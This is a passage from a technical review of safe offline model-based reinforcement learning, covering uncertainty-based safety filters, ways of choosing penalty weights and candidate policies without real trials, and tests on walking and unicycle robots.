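- Every state and action along the way lies in a region where the models are certain enough.
- The plan ends in a set of states where a controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

UPSi measures certainty with the fraction K from Infoprop, averaged over the components of the state. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the walking robot's push-off from a deep crouch, where disagreement among the models lowers K to 0.07. But if the models also predict a variance of 0.04 for the full-torque lunge, their close agreement gives K = 0.91, and the threshold would allow the lunge.

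The paper's main theorem is that UPSi's predicted regions contain every state the real system can reach. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and bounded noise, and it borrows Infoprop's assumptions that, within the certain region, the models do not underestimate the noise and have negligible bias. The shared mistake about the lunge violates the assumption of negligible bias. UPSi also requires a safe initial controller. The experiments use a simplified version of UPSi, which was much safer than earlier neural-network filters and performed about as well as MBPO without a filter.

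### Dyna-SAuR and CAPSULE

Planning at every step takes computing time. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, which instead trains a second policy to act as the filter. In each state, this filter policy sets a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. If the control policy proposes a forbidden action, the system takes the nearest permitted one.

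Training takes place in simulated rollouts. The filter policy receives 1 for every step on which the system is safe and the models are certain. If either condition fails, it receives −1/(1 − γ) and the rollout ends. A small charge for restrictive boundaries stops it from blocking everything. Its learned value Q also gives a lower bound on the expected time until failure:

expected steps until failure ≥ log( (1 − Q(1 − γ)) / 2 ) / log γ

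With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. A value of 90 implies at least 298 steps on average before the system fails or enters an uncertain region. This bound holds in the model and applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established safe RL methods, both on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated walker. However, Dyna-SAuR provides no rigorous guarantees, as Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 overview. It also relies on data from real trials to expand the region of low uncertainty and make the filter less restrictive.

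CAPSULE, from Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, trains its ensemble offline but then learns the policy on the real system. It uses a control barrier function, a measure h that, unlike the h above, is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Each action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state)

so the system can approach the boundary only gradually. Suppose a robot must not lean beyond 20 degrees, h is the remaining margin in degrees and α = 0.1. At a lean of 10 degrees, the margin after the next step must be at least 9. To be cautious, CAPSULE subtracts a multiple of the predicted standard deviation from the predicted next state. If the models predict a margin of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, subtracting two standard deviations leaves 8.7, and CAPSULE corrects the action.

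CAPSULE has two weaknesses as a guarantee of safety. First, the standard deviation in its formula is the average noise that the ensemble members predict, so disagreement between their means does not widen the margin. Second, when no action satisfies the condition, the program relaxes it by a slack ε. A slack of 0.5 on every step would let the lean settle at 25 degrees, five degrees beyond the limit. Narava and colleagues report that CAPSULE achieves returns comparable to those of existing methods on Safety-Gymnasium, with significantly fewer violations.

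### A limit on every sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a safety guarantee for the rule that a policy must stay within the limit under every model. Its method, SBSRL, samples M possible versions of the dynamics and trains a policy whose expected cost stays below a tightened limit in all of them. The proof uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. If M is large enough, at least one sample is close to the true dynamics with high probability. A policy that meets the tightened limit in every sample then meets the original limit on the real system.

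The required number of samples is

M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp( −d(B²/2 + φ) ) )

where δ is the allowed probability of failure, d is the number of state components, B bounds the distance between the true dynamics and an initial guess, and φ grows as the required closeness increases. With δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ = 3, a system with one component needs 98 samples. With HalfCheetah's 17 components, the bound is about 2 × 10²⁶. Vignola and colleagues note that the bound covers the worst case and that far fewer samples were enough in practice. Still, it shows how little formal assurance five agreeing models provide.

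The guarantee also requires an initial policy that is safe under all the dynamics considered possible at the start. Vignola and colleagues argue that without such prior knowledge nobody can certify any policy as safe. They built a version with neural-network ensembles for larger problems, but the proof does not cover it.

| Method | Trials on the real system | Proven guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
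| CAP | needed to tune κ | average cost within the limit | few states, each action counted |
| PROCO | none | recognises infeasible states | true next state among the predictions |
| UNISafe | none to train the filter | few false alarms on familiar data | new runs resemble the calibration data |
| UPSi | needed | predicted region contains every outcome | unbiased models in the certain region |
| Dyna-SAuR | needed | none for the real system | – |
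| CAPSULE | needed to train the policy | stays in the safe set | model error within the margin, no slack |
| SBSRL | needed | average cost within the limit in every episode | Gaussian process, safe initial policy |

Some of these filters could probably also run with a model trained only on logged data. The region where the model's uncertainty is low would then never grow, so the filter would stay as restrictive as it was at the start.

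### When careful data are enough

Under some conditions, pessimism produces safe behaviour without a cost function. The implicit constraint that Li and colleagues call the "survival instinct" works like a cost of 1 for every state and action outside the log's coverage and 0 for everything else. If all the logged states are safe, staying within them is safe too.

Their guarantee limits the discounted probability that the policy has ever left the logged states:

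(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ × Prob(the policy has left the logged states by step t) ≤ ι

The bound ι shrinks towards zero with more data and stronger pessimism. When γ = 0.99, a bound of ι = 0.01 corresponds to leaving the logged states about once in 10,000 steps.

The result requires three conditions, plus some technical ones:

- The log covers the states and actions of the best policy.
- The method is pessimistic enough and has enough data.
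- For good performance under wrong rewards, the log must have a "positive bias". This means that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward is also close to the best policy for the true one.

A small grid world, where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava, shows how such a bias arises. Recording stopped early whenever an agent touched the lava, so the longest recorded paths came from agents that reached the key and stayed there. Pessimistic value iteration favours long paths because it assigns the lowest value to whatever follows the end of a short one. It reached the key even when the rewards were all zero, random or reversed. Plain imitation failed because an action that appears in the log can still lead to a place where the recording ended.

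If the members of an ensemble share a mistake, the ensemble may not detect that a policy has left the data, and then the survival instinct fails. Li and colleagues also warn that logged data can be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward may produce the wrong behaviour.

In the delivery vehicle example, the penalty's effect depends on what driving the log contains. If the owner deletes all the fast driving, the models' uncertainty about it, u, might rise from 0.01 to 0.5. Fast driving then has a penalised reward of 2 − 0.5λ, against 1 − 0.01λ for slow driving, so the policy slows down once λ exceeds about 2. Deleting the scrapes along with the fast driving makes the uncertainty penalty protective, but it also removes the examples needed to train a cost model to recognise a scrape.

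## How can the policy be checked before use, and how has it done on real machines?

Training with an uncertainty penalty produces many candidate policies, one for each combination of λ, threshold and stopping point. An engineer has to choose among them before any has run on the real system. Most benchmark papers avoid this difficulty by testing the candidates in the simulator that stands in for the real system. Some newer methods use only the logged data and often pick good settings, but they cannot detect a mistake shared by all the models in the ensemble. On a real four-legged robot, a policy trained with the penalty has produced slightly better walking than one trained in a carefully tuned simulator, although most of the penalised policy's training data was also simulated.

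### How benchmark papers choose λ

Yu and colleagues chose MOPO's λ and rollout length for each D4RL dataset by final performance, averaged over three training runs per combination. Kidambi and colleagues tuned MOReL's threshold for each dataset, and *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) cites MOReL as an example of extensive tuning on the target environment. The searches by Lu and colleagues and the tuning of NEUBAY also relied on simulator returns. The stopping point usually isn't chosen this way, since keeping the policy from a fixed final round requires no trials.

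The resulting scores measure a procedure that includes trials on the "real" system. Jackson and colleagues distinguish this from zero-shot offline RL, in which an engineer trains one policy and deploys it directly. They also point out that two scores are not comparable if one method was tuned more than the other. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers 114 datasets, reports that extensive tuning greatly improved on published settings and changed the algorithms' ranking.

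A partial remedy is to use the same settings for a whole group of tasks. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) does this because tuning on each dataset gives an overly optimistic picture of offline use. It takes its main settings from earlier methods instead of choosing the ones that give the highest return. An engineer with a new machine may have no earlier method whose settings can be copied. The scale of ensemble spread also differs between systems, so a λ that works on one robot may be useless on another.

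The benchmarks also help model-based methods by supplying a rule for when a simulated rollout has ended, for instance because the robot has fallen. Earlier methods use this rule. Jackson and colleagues do the same to keep their results comparable, but call it an unrealistic assumption. For a real machine, someone has to write the rule or learn it from the log.

### Why the training model is a poor judge

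The simplest offline check is to run the finished policy in the dynamics models and add up the rewards. This check fails for the full-torque lunge, which returns 300 in the models but 3 on the real robot, because the policy was trained to score well in these same models.

Choosing among finished policies by their estimated returns adds its own bias. Suppose 20 policies all have a true return of 100, and a model's estimates of their returns have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 119. A second model, with errors independent of the first, would estimate the chosen policy's return at about 100. It therefore helps to set aside part of the log to train a separate model used only for evaluation, though this leaves less data for the models used to train the policy. The separate model is still trained on data from the same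 log, so if no logged walk contains a fall, it too may predict a return of 300 for the lunge.

Other estimators do not need a dynamics model. They belong to off-policy evaluation, which means estimating one policy's return from data that another policy produced:

- **Importance sampling** reweights logged walks by how likely the new policy was to take the same actions. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each logged action, a walk of 100 steps gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few walks can therefore decide the whole estimate.
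- **Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE)** learns the value of one fixed policy by moving Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) on the logged transitions, then averages Q over the starting states. The policy does not change during evaluation, so it cannot seek out overrated actions. But Q may still be wrong for actions that the log lacks.
- **Doubly robust estimators** combine the two.

These estimators have settings too, and researchers usually tune them with online data, as Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

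Another option, which takes less computation, is to reuse the value network from training. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), on deciding how long buses should wait at stops, ranks policies by their average estimated value in the last round of training. In simulated tests of 100 episodes per policy, this was enough to find one that performed well. But the ranking uses the same network that shaped the policy, so it has the same weakness as evaluating a policy with the dynamics model used to train it.

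### Choosing λ with an ensemble

Fellows and colleagues developed TOReL, a procedure that tunes existing offline methods, including MOPO and MOReL, without any trials. For a penalty method, it works roughly like this:

1. Train ensembles with different settings. Prefer those with small errors on the recorded data and with a spread about as large as the error of the average prediction.
2. Train one policy for each candidate λ.
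3. Simulate each policy in the ensemble's members and take the median return.
4. Keep the λ whose policy has the highest median.

The first step is to check whether the ensemble is overconfident, meaning that its members agree on wrong answers. Fellows and colleagues combine the ensemble's prediction error and spread into a measure called the posterior information loss, which is the expected KL divergence between the ensemble and the true dynamics. They prove that this measure bounds how much return the policy can lose when it maximises average return over the models.

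The weak point is that this check only covers recorded transitions. The running example shows the consequence when each of the five models simulates three behaviours of the walking robot, assuming that the push-off's true speed is 1.0:

| Behaviour | Median return | Range over the five models | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strides | 100 | 98 to 102 | 100 |
| Repeated push-offs from a crouch | 100 | 0 to 200 | 100 |
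| Full-torque lunges | 300 | 290 to 310 | 3 |

The engineer can tell from the wide range for the push-offs that the estimate is unreliable. The lunge has a narrow range and the highest median, so the procedure would select any λ small enough to allow it. Choosing λ by return in the models can therefore remove the protection λ was meant to provide.

In tests, the approach worked better than this example suggests. Fellows and colleagues predicted returns using SOReL, a related method that trains on the average over the ensemble without a penalty. Its average error was 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for FQE. The HalfCheetah figures exclude the smaller datasets whose estimates the overconfidence check had flagged as unreliable. On Hopper the check flagged no estimates, but the range of predicted returns stayed wide. When SOReL's predictions were wrong on small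 datasets, they tended to be too low. The researchers had collected the datasets themselves to cover varied behaviour, which makes prediction easier than with a narrow industrial log.

Fellows and colleagues do not expect TOReL to estimate returns accurately for policies from methods such as MOPO, so it only needs to rank them correctly. Its predicted returns had a strong and statistically significant correlation with the true returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the ten tasks that allowed a comparison with off-policy evaluation, TOReL achieved such a correlation on six, FQE on four, and importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator on one each. These results come from single training runs, since repeating about 2,000 experiments was too expensive. TOReL is therefore a sensible way to narrow down λ, but on more than a third of the tasks its ranking was not reliably informative.

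### Decision-targeted digital twins

A digital twin is a model of a real system that people use to simulate decisions before making them. In *DT²*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) tested how well different models rank a given set of policies, which is what an engineer needs when choosing among candidates. In each of six simulated tasks, the candidates were six policies saved at regular intervals during one online training run. The log contained runs of all six, and long simulations in the true environment gave the correct ranking.

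The table gives the Spearman correlation between each evaluator's ranking and the true ranking, averaged over ten runs. The ordinary model is a single network trained to predict the next state.

| Evaluator | Pendulum | Lunar lander | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO-style ensemble | 0.47 | 0.62 | −0.27 | 0.21 | −0.51 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| MOReL-style ensemble | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | −0.29 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
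| Ordinary model | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.48 | −0.09 | 0.61 |
| FQE | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| DT² | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The MOPO-style ensemble ranked policies poorly, and on Hopper and the cheetah it tended to rank them in reverse order. The MOReL-style ensemble did better but also failed on the cheetah. On Hopper, choosing the top-ranked policy lost 8.50 units of return with the MOPO-style ensemble and 0.51 with the MOReL-style one.

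The penalty may explain part of this. Suppose one policy returns 80 and loses 10 to the penalty, while another returns 90 and loses 30. Their penalised returns are 70 and 60, so the worse policy ranks first. Penalising uncertainty can be useful in training, but it distorts a comparison between policies that the log covers about equally well, as it does here.

DT² trains a model specifically for ranking. It estimates the value of each candidate with FQE and calculates the difference Δ for every pair. It then trains the model on a weighted sum of the usual prediction loss and

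ranking loss = 1 − average over pairs of tanh(Δ/α) × tanh(Δ̂/α)

where Δ̂ is the difference that the model predicts and α sets how sharply the loss separates close pairs. The loss is small when the model orders the pairs as FQE does, and nearly equal pairs hardly count. Amad and van der Schaar also prove why ordinary training can fail. If a model cannot represent the system exactly, then minimising its one-step error leads to a wrong ranking for some reward and some set of policies. The model may spend its capacity on details that have no effect on the comparison.

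On average across five network designs, DT² raised the correlation from 0.45 to 0.66, and choosing the top-ranked policy lost 54% less return. Its one-step error was 17% higher. The table shows higher correlations because it uses the best design for each task, which someone could identify only by knowing the true ranking. FQE alone reached a correlation of 0.82, so the main reason to prefer DT² is that people can inspect its simulated runs.

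Offline selection is usually harder than this test because a newly trained policy has no runs in the log. In a cancer-treatment simulator, Amad and van der Schaar also ranked 11 treatment policies not used in training. The correlation was 0.50 with DT² and 0.40 with ordinary training, so both methods still had difficulty ranking unfamiliar policies.

### Spending a few real trials

If the real system allows a few supervised trials, an engineer can use them to choose among the finished policies. Jackson and colleagues simulate this with a bandit algorithm, which divides trials between the policy that looks best so far and those that have had few tests. In each simulation, the algorithm chooses among eight policies drawn at random from 20, and each trial provides the return of one episode.

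The first few trials do not always improve the choice of policy. Jackson and colleagues use the term "distractors" for policies that have a mediocre average but occasionally score very high. Suppose one policy always scores 80, while three others each score 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. After one trial of each, the chance that at least one of the three looks better than the reliable policy is 87.5%. On a real machine, the low-scoring episodes might also cause damage.

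Under this protocol, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never beat behaviour cloning on the non-locomotion tasks, however many trials the algorithm used. Part of the problem was how they trained the policy. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's dynamics models but trained the policy with ReBRAC, a model-free method that keeps actions close to those in the log, the combination outperformed the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets.

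### Walking robots trained offline

The Offline Robotic World Model project is the most direct test of the penalty on hardware. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, and Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29. To their knowledge, this was the first time offline model-based RL with an uncertainty penalty had controlled a physical robot on a full-scale task. They have since changed the title of their paper, which now begins *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model*.

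The dynamics model takes the last 32 measurements, sampled 50 times a second, and predicts the next one. During training, it predicts eight steps ahead from its own outputs to teach it to limit accumulated errors. The uncertainty u is the variance across the mean predictions of the model's five ensemble members.

Policy training uses the penalised reward r − λu, where r mainly rewards following a commanded velocity. Li and colleagues replaced MOPO's soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they consider more reliable for legged robots. PPO limits how far each update changes the policy. In each of 2,500 rounds, 4,096 simulated robots walk for 100 steps, for a total of about a billion simulated steps, or 237 days of walking.

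With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the learned model but failed outside it, where the robots collided or could not walk. At 2.0 or above, the robots often stood still or made only small movements. Li and colleagues found the best value, 1.0, by testing the policies outside the learned model, so they did not choose λ offline.

In simulation, leaving out the penalty did little harm for a robot arm that had to reach a target when the data covered the task well. On both walking robots, training without the penalty led to falls and collisions. On the walking tasks, MOPO's original combination of a penalty with soft actor-critic also did much worse than PPO with a penalty, so changing the policy training method mattered too.

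For the hardware tests on ANYmal, the training data mixed simulated and real walking. A velocity-tracking policy collected about an hour of real data, roughly 200,000 transitions. During collection, the program rejected commands that would take the robot outside a rectangular boundary. If it found no acceptable command, it sent the robot back towards the centre. The table shows the researchers' scaled performance scores for the real robot.

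| Training data or policy | Performance on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated transitions | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Policy trained online in a tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The best mixture clearly outperformed the policy that collected the data, but its lead over the policy trained online in a simulator was small compared with the variation between runs. The paper reports collecting only 200,000 transitions and does not explain where the larger amounts of real data came from.

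Performance fell when real data made up more than a fifth of the total. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of failures in the real data, since the robot had walked carefully and rarely got into trouble. The simulated data contained falls and also recorded when the feet and knees touched the ground, which the real data did not. The results therefore support reusing simulated and real logs together, but do not show that a log of careful operation on a real machine is enough.

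Li and colleagues also compared penalty weights of λ = 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 on hardware, but they describe the results only in words. The robot had unstable gaits and frequent collisions at 0.2, walked stably at 1.0, and barely moved at 2.0. They did not test λ = 0 on hardware, so the comparison with no penalty comes only from simulation. Singh found that the released ANYmal model ranks errors well but greatly understates their size. This is consistent with the hardware results, since a well-chosen λ can make up for an ensemble spread that is too small at each step.

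### A racing robot that kept collecting data

The Mini Wheelbot is a small unicycle robot that falls over unless its controller reacts very quickly. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe using Infoprop to teach it to race. Infoprop ends simulated rollouts where the models are too uncertain, instead of lowering the reward. The robot collected data with its current policy, a computing cluster retrained the ensemble and the policy, and the robot collected more data with the new policy.

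After 11 minutes of real driving, the learned policy substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans ahead with a nonlinear model. This is good evidence that an ensemble with limits on uncertainty can serve as a simulator for a fast, unstable machine, but not that it would work for strictly offline control, because each new round of driving could correct model errors the previous policy had exploited.
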